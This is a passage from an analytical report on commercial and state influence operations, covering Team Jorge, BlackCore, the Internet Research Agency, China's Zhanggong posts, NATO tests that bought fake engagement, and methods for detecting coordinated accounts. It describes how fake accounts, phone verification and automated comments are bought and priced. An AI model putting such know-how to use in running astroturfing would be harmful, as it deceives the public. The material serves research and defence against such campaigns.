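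Stanford's *Mind Farce* examined 259 Facebook profiles, 107 Instagram accounts, 42 Pages and nine groups that Meta removed in August 2022. Meta linked them all to Mind Force, an Israeli public relations firm. They posted about Palestinian, Angolan and Nigerian politics.

Clients lose control in exchange for this distance. They can't easily check the work, and they can hardly sue a contractor for failing to deliver fake comments. One would expect exaggerated reports like those of the Social Design Agency in such a market.

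### Veles and advertising income

Some people write false political news to earn advertising money, without a client. In November 2016 Craig Silverman and Lawrence Alexander of BuzzFeed News traced at least 140 websites about American politics to Veles, a town of about 45,000 people in what is now North Macedonia. Teenagers and young men ran many of the sites. They copied or invented sensational stories, mostly favourable to Donald Trump, spread the links on Facebook and earned money from adverts on their pages. Some had also tried aiming stories at supporters of Bernie Sanders, but those drew fewer readers.

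In 2017 Samanth Subramanian reported in *Wired* that an 18-year-old from Veles, Macedonia, had earned almost $16,000 from two false news sites in about four months. His monthly income was roughly ten times the country's average wage of $371.

Someone paid a fee for political work doesn't depend on clicks for that income, and can't switch to another candidate because readers prefer that one. Advertising can therefore give investigators a clue to why a site exists. A site crowded with adverts may be covering its costs, whereas Doppelganger's operators bought adverts to bring readers to copied newspapers, which was unlikely to make a profit.

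The two businesses can overlap. In 2018 the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project and its partners reported that a Macedonian lawyer involved in the early Veles sites had worked with American conservative publishers. This complicates the story that the sites were the work of bored teenagers, but it doesn't show that the 140 websites were a commissioned campaign.

Similar businesses now operate in France. Anne-Sophie Dhiver, Viginum's deputy head, described foreign opportunists who publish sensational material about French politics in an interview with Pédech (2026) for *Ingérences numériques étrangères*. They earn money from automated advertising, platform payments to creators, or the sale of their accounts. She said this activity was clearly accelerating and often met all the French criteria for foreign digital interference, even though the people behind it had no political aim.

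Account sales can also help influence operations, because a political buyer can acquire a Page along with the audience someone else built for profit.

### What Philippine operators told researchers

Jonathan Corpus Ong and Jason Cabañes (2018) described paid political work in detail in *Architects of Networked Disinformation*. They interviewed 20 people who did this work in the Philippines, from managers to junior staff, and observed Facebook groups and Twitter accounts over about a year.

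Advertising and public relations strategists ran the campaigns. Many of them also had ordinary corporate clients, and they used the same skills for politicians, setting the objective, choosing the message and assembling a team. They hired influencers with anonymous accounts, often pages of jokes or inspirational quotations, which had between 50,000 and two million followers. The influencers slipped political messages in among their usual posts.

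The lowest-ranked workers operated fake accounts. They posted prepared text in community groups and under news stories to create what Ong and Cabañes called "illusions of engagement". Some were recent graduates or online freelancers, and others were junior staff in politicians' offices.

Pay depended on rank. Strategists negotiated fees with the client, and influencers were paid per campaign, with rewards for posts that did well. Operators of fake accounts received small fixed sums and had to meet daily quotas.

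None of the interviewees called themselves trolls. Strategists compared the job with marketing any other product. Others said it was only a sideline, or pointed to people they thought behaved worse. The division of labour made such excuses easier, since the operators had not written the messages and the strategists had not posted them.

These interviews show that not all influence operations are organized like the Internet Research Agency. Prosecutors could describe that company's office, departments and shifts, but the Philippine campaigns relied on temporary teams of people with other jobs, so closing one company would not have ended them. The strategists also worked for politicians from rival camps, so they could still sell their skills whichever side lost.

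Interviews with twenty people who agreed to talk cannot show how big the industry was, and the interviewees may have left out the work they were most ashamed of. But the strategists and the people they hired described the same hierarchy, even though they had different reasons to distort their accounts.

### Team Jorge

Undercover reporters hear sales pitches, so they have to allow for boasting. Between July and December 2022, three reporters from Radio France, *Haaretz* and *TheMarker* posed as consultants whose client wanted to delay an election in an African country. They secretly recorded more than six hours of meetings with Team Jorge, a group of Israeli contractors led by Tal Hanan, a former special forces operative. Forbidden Stories coordinated publication in February 2023.

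In his sales pitch, Hanan said that the group had worked on 33 presidential-level campaigns and succeeded in 27. He also claimed that it controlled more than 30,000 fake personas through software called Advanced Impact Media Solutions, or AIMS. His price for interfering in an election was between €6 million and €15 million.

The reporters confirmed some of the technical claims. To test the software, they had the team spread a false rumour that Emmanuel, an emu famous on social media, had died. The hashtag #RIP_Emmanuel appeared, which gave the reporters a set of accounts that they knew belonged to Team Jorge. They used those to find others, which had taken part in campaigns in about 20 countries, mostly over commercial disputes. Meta removed accounts connected to the software after the reporters shared a sample.

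Hanan also appeared to open the private accounts of political advisers in Kenya shortly before the country's 2022 election, and he sent a message from one adviser's Telegram account. The reporters later confirmed that the message had reached its recipient. In another meeting he played a report from the French channel BFM TV that he said his team had placed. The channel had broadcast the report and later dismissed the presenter.

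Nobody has confirmed the 27 victories. The Kenyan advisers worked for William Ruto, and the break-in evidently did not stop him from winning the election. A contractor can also claim credit when a client would have won anyway.

The price Hanan quoted the reporters is also doubtful. According to leaked emails, he asked the consultancy Cambridge Analytica in 2015 for $160,000 for eight weeks' work in a Latin American country. Even the lower figure he gave the reporters was more than thirty times that amount. He may have raised his prices, offered a much larger service or started with a high price because the customers seemed rich. He denied any wrongdoing.

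### An Israeli network with several clients

The Israel-based operation in Meta's August 2026 report suggests how such a business might work now. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, 1,044 Instagram accounts and four Pages. About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts, and 32,500 followed the Pages. The operators spent only about $100 on adverts.

They called their method "Mother-Child". A few main accounts posed as local news sources, religious organisations or activists, and clusters of cruder automated accounts left AI-written comments under their posts. The comments were meant to make the platform show the main accounts to more people without the clients paying for adverts.

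Before France's municipal elections in March 2026, the network created brands that attacked candidates and warned of the country's "Islamization". It also targeted New York's mayoral campaign with a small cluster of bots. Meta believes there were several clients, which is reasonable because the same tactics served largely unrelated causes, but it named neither the clients nor the firm.

#### Viginum's investigation of BlackCore

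In June 2026, Viginum described a very similar operation, which it calls Rokh Solis. Its operators created four websites in February to attack the left-wing party La France Insoumise, and spread accusations that some of its candidates had committed crimes. One site claimed to help Muslim voters find sympathetic candidates. The operators invented an Islamist group to praise it and a Catholic nationalist movement to denounce it.

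The agency linked the operation to BlackCore, an Israeli business that advertised influence services to governments. BlackCore does not appear to be on Israel's company register. It claimed to have 1,600 fake personas on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Its only LinkedIn post had 32 reactions, all from fake accounts.

The stronger evidence includes Hebrew characters in the titles of image files on the site for Muslim voters, and two TikTok accounts connected with the operation that were located in Israel. Viginum also noted that a website called "paullussac" shared internet addresses with BlackCore's site, but this is weak evidence of a link because the addresses belong to Wix, a website-building service that hosts many unrelated customers.

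Viginum called BlackCore the probable source of the campaigns but could not establish exactly which company did what, because several Israeli firms shared parts of the infrastructure. Reuters' *Israeli firm BlackCore suspected of meddling in New York and Scotland votes* (2026) quotes Viginum's head, Marc-Antoine Brillant, as saying it was still unclear who had commissioned the work in France. Dhiver told Pédech that Viginum's methods, which rely on public sources, could not trace a client.

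Meta's network and Rokh Solis both involved France's municipal elections, New York and several of the same African countries, but neither Meta nor Viginum says they are one operation. The two descriptions differ on Angola, where Meta reported messages against the government and Viginum found accounts promoting the government and its party. One firm could have served both sides, or these could be two separate businesses.

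BlackCore's link with the Angolan government is better documented. One of the company's web pages referred to training for the government in February 2026. The Citizen Lab's *BlackCore's Influence Operations for Hire* (2026) describes a training programme in which Angolan government employees launched an influence operation under supervision. A government trained this way can later run operations itself, which leaves investigators no contractor to identify.

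The French campaign reached few people. On 5 March its main account on X had 416 followers, 403 of them accounts created the day before. Three days later it had 13 followers, probably because X had suspended many of these accounts.

### Buying fake engagement to test the platforms

Since 2019 the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, has regularly bought fake engagement to see what platforms do about it. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest round, which ran from September to November 2025.

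The researchers registered 28 fake accounts, four on each of seven platforms, and published 126 posts on harmless, non-political subjects. They then ordered engagement from ten sellers, and more than 30,000 fake accounts delivered 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares.

The order was cheap, though its exact cost is uncertain. The centre gives the same figure, €252, for this order and for a separate test with adverts. The two parts of the advert test cost €130 and €121, a total of €251, so the figure for the main order may be a mistake. The ten cryptocurrency payments the centre traced came to about $230, which suggests that the true cost was at least similar.

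The table gives the main results. The account prices are market averages, and the last column compares the number of fake comments delivered under adverts with the number ordered.

| Platform | Price of a fake account (euro cents) | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement left after four weeks | Comments delivered under adverts after 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 79% | Under 1% |
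| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 84% | 340% |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 68% or 83% | 0% |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 43% | About 25% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 56% | About 21% |
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | 70% | Not tested |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 100% | Not tested |

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give two different figures for the engagement left on TikTok, one in their text and one in their data table.

Platforms removed an average of 50.4% of the fake accounts, up from 13% in 2024. That average combines seven very different rates, and without VKontakte, a Russian network, it would be about 43%.

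Removing a fake account does not necessarily remove the engagement it generated, so visitors can still see inflated numbers on a post. VKontakte deleted nearly all the fake accounts, but 70% of the engagement remained. On Bluesky, more than half of the accounts disappeared, but the engagement did not fall at all.

Speed matters more than the final count in many real campaigns. Sellers delivered about 76.5% of the order within 72 hours, down from 96% the year before. In the port example, residents joined the quarrel by the first evening, so deleting the four hundred bots a month later would have been too late.

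The centre treats slow delivery as a sign that a platform is resisting manipulation. That is often reasonable, but some sellers spread an order over several days to make it look natural, and others are unreliable. A single round of purchases can't fully separate the effect of the platform's defences on delivery time from the effect of the seller's behaviour.

#### Adverts from bought accounts

For the advert test, the researchers bought ready-made advertising accounts for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and set one up themselves on X. For €130, the adverts received 206,234 views and 200 likes. The views came through the platforms' own advertising systems rather than from fake accounts, so many of the viewers were probably real people. If so, they were not very interested, because only about one view in a thousand led to a like.

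The researchers also ordered fake comments on the adverts. On Instagram, more than three comments appeared for each one they had paid for (340%). The sellers may have sent extra because they expected Instagram to delete many of them. On TikTok no comments appeared, even though TikTok had removed only 4% of the fake accounts in the main test. No platform was the strictest on every measure, so a ranking would depend on the measure chosen.

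Reporting fake accounts had little effect. When the researchers reported a sample of the accounts, no platform removed more than a quarter of them, and X removed 2.5%. TikTok removed the fake activity from the posts that the centre had shown it but left similar activity on the other posts.

#### Who else uses the sellers

Test purchases show that a service exists, what it costs and whether a platform stops it, but they reveal little about who else is buying. The centre therefore looked at what the accounts that delivered its order were promoting for other customers. Most of it was cryptocurrency scams, commercial promotion and other non-political material.

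Some of the fake accounts' activity was political. Accounts on X shared posts against the Democratic Party, and others on Bluesky followed critics of Donald Trump. Some followed Indian politicians or opponents of Argentina's president. Accounts on four platforms promoted China's military strength.

Some of these politicians and pages may not have been customers. Fake accounts often follow well-known people to look normal, and an admirer or an opponent could have placed the order. The centre bought engagement only for harmless posts, so its results don't establish whether platforms police political posts more strictly. Test purchases like these also can't show that the engagement changed anyone's mind.

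The payments suggest that much of the trade is small. Latvia's financial intelligence unit could trace four of the ten payments to addresses that appeared to belong to sellers. One seller, probably based in Russia, had received about $265,000 in 681 payments over 26 months, an average of about $390. Another had received about $124,000 in 1,307 payments, an average of about $95. These totals are minimums, since sellers may use other addresses, but they are much smaller than the sums Team Jorge quoted for an election. The first seller was very busy in 2024, but its business fell sharply after that year's many elections. Lower political demand could explain the fall, but so could a move to another address.

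### A daily price index

The NATO centre records prices only when it makes test purchases. Researchers at the University of Cambridge track them daily through the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which they launched in December 2025 and which covers more than 500 online platforms.

Most platforms send a code by text message to confirm a new account, so anyone who wants thousands of accounts needs thousands of phone numbers. Sellers rent out numbers for this purpose, and the index records their prices by platform and country. In its first year, the average price was about $0.10 for a British number, $0.26 for an American one and $4.93 for a Japanese one. Stricter rules on buying SIM cards probably account for part of the difference.

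The index measures the cost of verification, which is only one part of the price of a finished account, and the two can move in opposite directions. Between 2024 and 2025, the lowest verification price for VKontakte fell, while ready-made VKontakte accounts rose in price more than those on any other platform in the NATO centre's comparison.

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues suggest that a high price for fake accounts partly reflects a platform's efforts to stop them. X doesn't fit that idea well, because its accounts cost just over one cent even though it removed 82% of the accounts that delivered the purchased engagement. Fake engagement on X was the most expensive of the seven platforms. Perhaps accounts on X are easy to create but don't last, and sellers charge customers for the replacements.

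The Cambridge researchers also compared prices with the dates of national elections in 61 countries. In the month before a vote, the price of verifying an account rose by about 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. These services can reveal a user's phone number, so an account posing as a local voter needs a local number, whereas an operator can register a Facebook account with a number from almost anywhere. The increases are consistent with political buyers entering the market before elections, but the sellers' price lists do not show who bought the numbers or how they used them.

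## What troll accounts posted: studies of released and leaked archives

To study what paid trolls post from day to day, researchers use large archives of posts that were leaked or that platforms released after takedowns. Price lists and sales pitches are poor guides to this daily activity.

### How researchers code an archive

Researchers use a method called content coding to sort archives that are too large to understand just by reading, such as a set of two million tweets. They read part of the archive, draw up categories and write rules for each one. Two people then independently apply the rules to the same sample. If they mostly agree, the rules are clear enough to use on the rest. Coders can sort single posts or whole accounts. Sorting accounts is quicker, but it hides differences among an account's posts.

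The results mean little unless the accounts belonged to the operation. Suppose a researcher studying the port dispute collected every account that residents had accused of being fake. The collection would probably include the fake account of the furious docker, along with some real residents who held strong opinions, but it might miss the fake account of the polite economist. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that paid trolls are usually furious, because residents had mostly accused the angry accounts.

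China's "50 cent party" is a name for people who post on the government's behalf as if giving their own opinions, supposedly for 50 Chinese cents a post. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) first looked at 128 posts by people whom other users had accused of belonging to it. About 65% of the posts taunted foreign countries or argued about politics, as journalists and many scholars would have expected. But the accused included a comedian, a lawyer and a blogger known for criticising the government. The researchers also coded 200 posts that a leak had tied to government offices, and none of these taunted foreign countries or argued about politics.

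A platform's list is much more reliable than a collection of accusations, but it can contain mistakes. One list of accounts that Twitter tied to the IRA included 18 that seemed to belong to ordinary people.

### The Internet Research Agency's five account types

Linvill and Warren (2018), in *Troll Factories*, found those 18 accounts while studying a list of 3,841 that a committee of the US House of Representatives had published that June. They collected the accounts' tweets from 19 June 2015 to the end of 2017. They excluded 1,034 accounts that had not tweeted in that period and 1,472 that mostly used languages other than English, usually Russian. They also excluded the 18 ordinary users and six accounts that advertised things like diets and payday loans. This left 1,311 accounts and almost 1.9 million tweets.

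The researchers sorted 1,133 of these accounts into five types and left out the other 178 because they had posted too little. To test the categories, each researcher separately coded the same 50 accounts. Their agreement was 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

| Type, with Linvill and Warren's name for it | Accounts | Tweets | Share of sorted tweets | Pattern over time |
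|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-wing ("Right Troll") | 617 | 663,740 | 36% | Large bursts |
| Left-wing ("Left Troll") | 230 | 405,549 | 22% | Large bursts |
| Local news ("News Feed") | 54 | 567,846 | 30% | Steady |
| Hashtag games ("Hashtag Gamer") | 110 | 216,895 | 12% | Grew in early 2016, almost silent by summer 2017 |
| Alarmist hoaxes ("Fearmonger") | 122 | 10,161 | 0.5% | Around Thanksgiving 2015 |

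The right-wing accounts supported Donald Trump and attacked moderate Republicans as well as Democrats. They rarely mentioned taxes, abortion or regulation, all staple Republican subjects. The left-wing accounts wrote mainly about identity, especially race, and many imitated Black Lives Matter activists. They attacked Hillary Clinton and, during the primaries, praised Bernie Sanders.

The agency's local news accounts were city news feeds, such as @TodayPittsburgh. The hashtag accounts played a popular Twitter game in which users complete a phrase such as "things I learned from cartoons". Most of their answers were silly, but some mocked Clinton or immigrants. The game probably gave operators an easy way to reach people who would never have followed a political account.

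The hoax accounts spread an invented story that a company called Koch Foods had sold turkeys contaminated with salmonella just before Thanksgiving. The story accounted for about one in 200 of the sorted tweets.

Operators seem to have worked on one type of account at a time. On 12 September 2016 they began with hashtag games and moved on to right-wing accounts, and two days later they reversed the order. Before the final presidential debate that October, the hashtag accounts became very busy while the other types did little. Linvill and Warren concluded that the accounts within each type were interchangeable, so the agency could replace one that Twitter had banned. *Troll Factories* (Linvill and Warren, 2020), a later version of the study, extended the period to 2009–2018 and found the same five types.

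The most suspicious burst began at noon, Greenwich time, on 6 October 2016. Left-wing and right-wing accounts tweeted heavily for at least 14 hours, and about 32 hours after the burst began, WikiLeaks published the first emails stolen from Clinton's campaign chairman, John Podesta. The agency may have known that the emails were coming, or it may have planned a change for the last month of the campaign. In a separate article, Linvill and Warren (2020) found that both groups also began retweeting outside accounts at very high rates that day and were still doing so the following May, which would fit a planned change.

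Linvill and Warren described the listed accounts as human-run, but a team working for the US Senate found that many of the news accounts posted links automatically. Nearly a third of the sorted tweets may therefore have required very little writing.

### The Senate analyses

DiResta, Shaffer and colleagues were one of two teams that analysed data from Facebook, Twitter and Google for the Senate's intelligence committee in 2018. Their report, *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency*, counted about 10.4 million tweets, 116,205 Instagram posts, 61,483 Facebook posts and 1,107 YouTube videos.

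The researchers divided the agency's intended audiences into three groups: Black Americans, the left and the right. Of the agency's 81 Facebook Pages, 30 addressed Black Americans, 25 the right and only seven the left. The remaining 19 had hardly any posts. On YouTube, 96% of the videos were about Black Lives Matter and police violence. Linvill and Warren had classed accounts aimed at Black Americans as "left", which is defensible but makes the agency's focus on Black Americans harder to see.

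Most posts on a typical Page or account encouraged group pride and solidarity. Operators mixed in political messages styled to suit the group, such as a picture of Jesus in a Trump campaign hat for Christians. In the week of the 2016 election, the right-wing Pages warned that Clinton would steal the vote. Accounts aimed at Black Americans mostly ignored the election until the last days, then told readers to stay at home or vote for a minor candidate. An account posing as a liberal gay man told Clinton's supporters that they could vote online.

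DiResta and colleagues report that 11% of the content concerned the election, but they appear to have divided election posts by other posts rather than by all posts. By their own counts, about 686,000 election posts and 6.5 million others, the share was just under 10%.

*The IRA, Social Media and Political Polarization in the United States, 2012-2018*, by Howard, Ganesh and colleagues, found that the Internet Research Agency's Facebook output grew from an average of 360 posts a month in 2015 to 2,442 in 2016 and 4,234 in 2017, so it posted more after the 2016 election than before. The five most shared and five most liked Facebook posts were about divisive subjects, including gun ownership, immigration and police violence. The top 20 Pages received 99% of all likes, shares and other engagement, so a count of everything the agency posted gives a poor picture of what most readers saw.

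### Kermit, jokes and local news

Some accounts changed identity completely. The Instagram account @army_of_jesus_ seems to have begun in 2015 with jokes about Kermit the Frog, then switched to *The Simpsons*, and turned to religion only after 915 posts. Another account posted local news about Jackson, Mississippi, for almost exactly a year, went silent, and returned the day after the 2016 election as an account for Black gun owners. DiResta and colleagues acknowledge that Facebook may have attributed some images to the wrong account, but they found several cases of the same pattern.

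The agency used similar material on Reddit, a discussion site. In April 2018, Reddit listed 944 accounts that it suspected of belonging to the IRA. These accounts had posted most often in r/funny, a forum for jokes, according to *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026).

In *Russian Trolls and Fake News*, Jensen (2018) also found that many of the agency's tweets from 2014 and early 2015 were inspirational sayings or remarks about popular culture. Jensen interpreted this as a traditional intelligence technique, in which an agent builds a relationship before bringing up politics. The posts fit that explanation, but some may have been filler, because former employee Lyudmila Savchuk's quota included twice as many non-political posts as political ones. An operator with such a quota might choose Kermit the Frog because it is easy. The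 changes of identity also suggest trial and error, since an agency that had planned a religious account would probably not have started with Kermit.

### Both sides of Black Lives Matter

Arif, Stewart and Starbird (2018), in *Acting the Part*, came across the agency's work by accident. For a study of activism, their group had collected 58.8 million tweets from 2016 containing words such as "shooting" and "gunman". In November 2017 Twitter released a list of 2,752 IRA accounts, and the researchers recognised some of the names. Twitter had already removed the accounts' tweets from public view, but the researchers still had copies.

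The researchers mapped who had retweeted whom in the part of the data about Black Lives Matter and police shootings, and found two largely separate communities on opposite sides of the argument. At least 29 of the agency's accounts were well connected, some in each community. The researchers then read those accounts' tweets, profiles and linked websites. They found that the operators had imitated ordinary members of each community, sometimes by acting out stereotypes of them, and had encouraged hostility towards the other side and distrust of the news media.

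Linvill and Warren could tell from the tweets alone that the agency ran accounts of both kinds. The retweet map shows that real users on each side passed the agency's posts along, but it does not measure how much of the anger came from Russia. The researchers chose 29 accounts because they were well connected, and the argument had been going on since 2013 without needing the agency's involvement.

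The same method could also draw people to street protests. Tian and Rizoiu recount that two groups of protesters faced each other outside an Islamic centre in Houston on 21 May 2016. The Facebook Page "Heart of Texas" had summoned one group and "United Muslims of America" the other, and the IRA ran both Pages. The agency's personas also argued with each other. The day before the presidential election, @TEN_GOP, posing as a conservative, told @Crystal1Johnson, posing as a Black activist, to "wake up" about Clinton. Former employees had described similar quarrels staged on local Russian forums.

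The agency posed as people on both sides but was not neutral. DiResta and colleagues found nothing favourable to Clinton on its Facebook Pages except one event, supposedly a march of Muslims who backed her. The right-wing Pages supported Trump almost from the start of the campaign.

### How much of it was false?

Jensen used 203,482 tweets published by NBC News to test whether the agency's accounts were mainly a source of false news. Only 34 of the 454 accounts, or 7.5%, mentioned news or journalism in their profiles. Jensen also identified the main topics of tweets from October and early November 2016, using software that groups words that often occur together. None of the 26 topics centred on a policy such as trade or health care. The most common concerned investigations and scandals around Clinton. Jensen concluded that the agency mostly appealed to people's identities by telling them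 who was on their side and who was corrupt, so fact-checking would do little to counter it.

The first figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it counts accounts rather than tweets. In Linvill and Warren's data, news accounts were less than 5% of accounts but produced 30% of the tweets. These accounts linked to real articles, though, so false news would still not be the agency's main product if measured by tweets.

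Software that groups words can't tell whether a statement about Clinton is true. DiResta and colleagues found thousands of tweets promoting conspiracy theories, most of them from right-wing personas, and 109 Facebook posts that stirred up fears of voter fraud. These posts did not imitate journalism, so a count of fake articles would miss them. Fabricated news was a small part of the agency's output. The share of posts containing some false claim was larger, but none of these studies measured it.

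### China's leaked emails

King and colleagues used leaked government emails, which an anonymous blogger released in December 2014. The emails came from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province. People had sent the office copies of their posts to prove that they had completed their assignments. The researchers extracted 43,757 posts from 2013 and 2014.

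More than 200 government agencies supplied 99.3% of these posts. The researchers found no sign that anyone was paid 50 cents, or any other fee, per post, and they think posting was probably part of the employees' existing jobs. They also looked for automation and found that people had written the posts.

Unlike the stereotypical paid troll, many of these employees appear to have posted under their real names. On Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service, the researchers classed 296 of the 498 known accounts as ordinary. These seemed to belong to real people, who mixed official messages with posts about their children or favourite pop stars. This was still astroturfing, because the employees passed off official messages as spontaneous. The other 202 accounts used invented names.

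The researchers sorted posts into five categories. "Cheerleading" covered patriotic slogans, encouragement, and gratitude to revolutionary heroes. Two coders agreed on 93% of a test sample, and software then estimated each category's share of each full collection.

| Category | Posts by accused people | Posts in the leaked emails | All posts by known Weibo accounts | Suspected accounts in 100 counties |
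|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taunting foreign countries | 29% | Almost none | Almost none | 4% |
| Argument over controversial subjects | 36% | Almost none | 6% | 4% |
| Uncontroversial praise or suggestions | 22% | 14% | 23% | 9% |
| Factual reports on government activity | 8% | Few | 20% | 18% |
| Cheerleading | 5% | 80% | 51% | 64% |

To check whether employees had sent the office only their most cheerful work, the researchers downloaded all 167,977 posts from the known Weibo accounts. Cheerleading was less dominant in these posts, but argument was still rare.

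The researchers had no leaked list for other counties, so they looked for accounts that had commented on or shared a county government's posts and had ten or fewer followers. This rule could also have picked up sincere admirers of the government. The researchers therefore sent private messages asking account holders whether they had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official term. Among those who replied, 59% of suspected employees said yes, compared with 57% of known employees and 19% of people who were very unlikely to be involved. The similar rates for suspected and known employees support the rule, although only 6.5% of the people contacted answered.

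#### The estimate of 448 million posts

King and colleagues estimated the national total for 2013 in five steps:

1. They counted 30,215 leaked posts from one 365-day period.
2. Their rule found 1,031 accounts in Zhanggong, but only 202 appeared in the emails. They assumed that the emails were missing posts in the same proportion, which gave 30,215 × 1,031 ÷ 202, or about 154,000 posts.
3. They divided this by the district's roughly 290,000 internet users, which gave 0.531 posts per user.
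4. They applied that rate to Jiangxi and got 10.65 million posts.
5. They divided 10.65 million by 14.68 million internet users in Jiangxi, which gave 0.7255 posts per user, and multiplied that by China's 617.58 million users to get 448 million.

The rate rises between the third and fifth steps only because the fourth step uses about 20 million internet users for Jiangxi and the fifth uses 14.68 million. Using either number in both steps keeps the rate at 0.531 and gives a national total of about 328 million.

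King and colleagues also wrote that the government had fabricated one in every 178 posts on commercial platforms. That ratio seems to include fabricated posts on government websites. Their figure of 212 million fabricated posts on commercial platforms, out of about 80 billion posts, gives roughly one in 380.

A larger uncertainty is whether Zhanggong was typical, since the estimate rests on that one district. The researchers did not calculate a margin of error, and they stated their assumptions so that others could change them. The result can fairly be summarized as "hundreds of millions", since 448 million is far too precise.

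#### Why the posts avoided argument

The posts came in bursts, several of them around events that could have led to protests. After riots in Shanshan, Xinjiang, the district sent an email at 5:30 pm that drew attention to popular posts about the violence. By 8 pm it reported having created hundreds of posts about local economic development and President Xi Jinping's "China Dream" slogan, among other subjects.

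King and colleagues concluded that the government wanted to distract people from anything that might bring crowds onto the streets. Changing the subject can end an argument that answering critics would tend to prolong. They also suggested that the leadership finds some criticism useful, because complaints show which local officials are doing badly.

The Shanshan emails are good evidence that the posts were meant to distract, because the posts followed the riots within hours and had nothing to do with them. The largest burst, more than 18,000 posts honouring martyrs around Qingming, is weaker evidence, because a propaganda office might publish such posts anyway during a festival for remembering the dead. King and colleagues point out that Qingming has also been an occasion for protest, so both explanations may be right. They could not measure whether the posts distracted anyone.

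### Inflaming and praising

The Russian and Chinese operators had different audiences. The IRA's American department addressed foreigners, and it had reason to keep their quarrels going because they suited its purposes. Zhanggong's employees addressed their own government's citizens, and their superiors feared an angry crowd.

An operator's task is a better guide to what it will post than its nationality. King and colleagues warned that China's public security agencies might work differently from its propaganda offices, and the Chinese "cyber special operations" that OpenAI described were full of smears and threats. Russian operators also spread praise, as in ANO Dialog's campaign for Kirill Dmitriev.

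### What newer studies add

*X-Troll* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines how troll posts persuade. Language experts labelled IRA tweets for their targets, their positive or negative tone and the ways operators made a persona credible. The study also covers three propaganda techniques that a post can use without making a false claim: emotionally loaded words, presenting a partisan opinion as what everybody thinks, and raising constant doubts without offering another explanation.

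The underlying data is old. Tian and colleagues used IRA tweets, and the Twitter archives in Tian and Rizoiu's 2026 study, which examines the timing of posts, not their content, end in 2020 at the latest. The studies that established what troll accounts post therefore describe operations from before generative AI became common. Meta and OpenAI have since published examples of AI-written posts, but examples chosen by a company don't show what proportion of an operation's output is argument, praise or filler.

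AI could change those proportions. In 2016 the account @Crystal1Johnson presented a television station's headline as its own words, and DiResta and colleagues thought such copying helped operators hide weak English. An operator with a chatbot no longer needs to copy, and can also produce harmless small talk with almost no effort. Recent posts might therefore contain more original text and more small talk than the older archives, but this prediction would need to be tested.

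### Missing material

The companies decided what the Senate's researchers could see and did not explain how they had identified the accounts. Facebook supplied only English-language activity and withheld the personal profiles and groups it had found. Google provided some of its data as documents that software could not read. None of the three companies provided users' comments, so the researchers could read the agency's posts but not most of the replies.

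These studies also cover only Russia and China, and for China the coding began with one district's emails. Researchers who work from a platform's list miss the accounts that the platform missed, so quiet accounts may be underrepresented in their data.

The archives may also lack deleted posts, unless somebody saved them before deletion, as Arif's team happened to do. They also lack private messages, which matter when operators recruit people. A coder who read only the IRA's public posts about its Florida rallies would not learn that it had paid an American to build a cage for one of them.

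## Measuring automation and coordination in platform data

Besides the text of each post, Twitter's archives recorded when it went out, whose post it shared and which software sent it. Researchers use these details to judge how much of an account's activity is automated and whether accounts are acting together. Either can occur without the other. A lone weather bot is automated but not coordinated with other accounts, while the docker, the economist and the mother in the port example are closely coordinated even though one employee types every word.

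### What software does for an account

Platforms let outside programs act for an account through an application programming interface (API). A developer registers an app, the account's owner authorises it, and the app can then post, like or follow without anybody opening the platform. Newspapers and shops routinely and openly use such apps.

*Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (Pote, Flammini and Menczer, 2026) describes how influence operations used such apps on Twitter. Twibble.io, a commercial service that turns a website's news feed into tweets, posted for both the IRA and a Venezuelan operation. Accounts in an Ecuadorian operation posted through the management tool MoreSocial.net and mixed political commentary with football and shopping offers.

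Software can also follow accounts and like posts. Thirty-three of the apps were online games from a family called RoundYearFun, whose players had complained that the games acted on Twitter without their knowledge. When the researchers connected a test account to one of the games, the game made the account follow three cryptocurrency accounts and like four posts about cryptocurrency, without any notification. An account can therefore be partly automated even if a real person owns it and writes every post.

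For a long time, replying to posts required a person, but the Israel-based influence operation for hire automated its comments too. The control panel for the 2024 Russian bot farm managed many personas at once. Operators now use language models to write both the posts and the code that logs the accounts in.

Most operators have good reason to combine software with human work. A program can supply four hundred likes more cheaply than an employee can, but a person has to think of an answer when a suspicious user asks a fake docker which pier he worked on. Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026) report in *Beyond Content* that 25.2% of the IRA accounts' actions on Reddit came within a minute of the previous one, compared with 12.8% for ordinary users. They suggest prepared or automated posting as an explanation, though a person pasting from a list could work as fast as a program.

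Many studies use a "bot score", an estimate of how automated an account looks, as a measure of deception. In *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, a survey of 125 papers, Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024) object that the scores are error-prone and that some bots openly declare themselves and do no harm. A paid troll who types every post by hand also gets a low score. Many researchers therefore now look for groups of accounts that behave alike.

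### Comparing accounts in pairs

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general method that many later studies follow. The method assumes that real users act more or less independently, so a surprising resemblance between two accounts needs an explanation.

1. Choose a trace, meaning a kind of behaviour that the suspected operation would repeat, such as sharing the same links or retweeting the same posts.
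2. List the items each account shared, drop accounts with too little activity, and give popular items less weight.
3. Compare every pair of accounts and calculate how similar their lists are.
4. Keep only the pairs with unusually high similarity.
5. Find the clusters that these pairs form, and read what the accounts posted.

Shared posts are the most common trace in the survey by Mannocci and colleagues. Others include replies, likes, follows, images, music on TikTok and reports against the same user. Two accounts can have these traces in common without any visible contact with each other.

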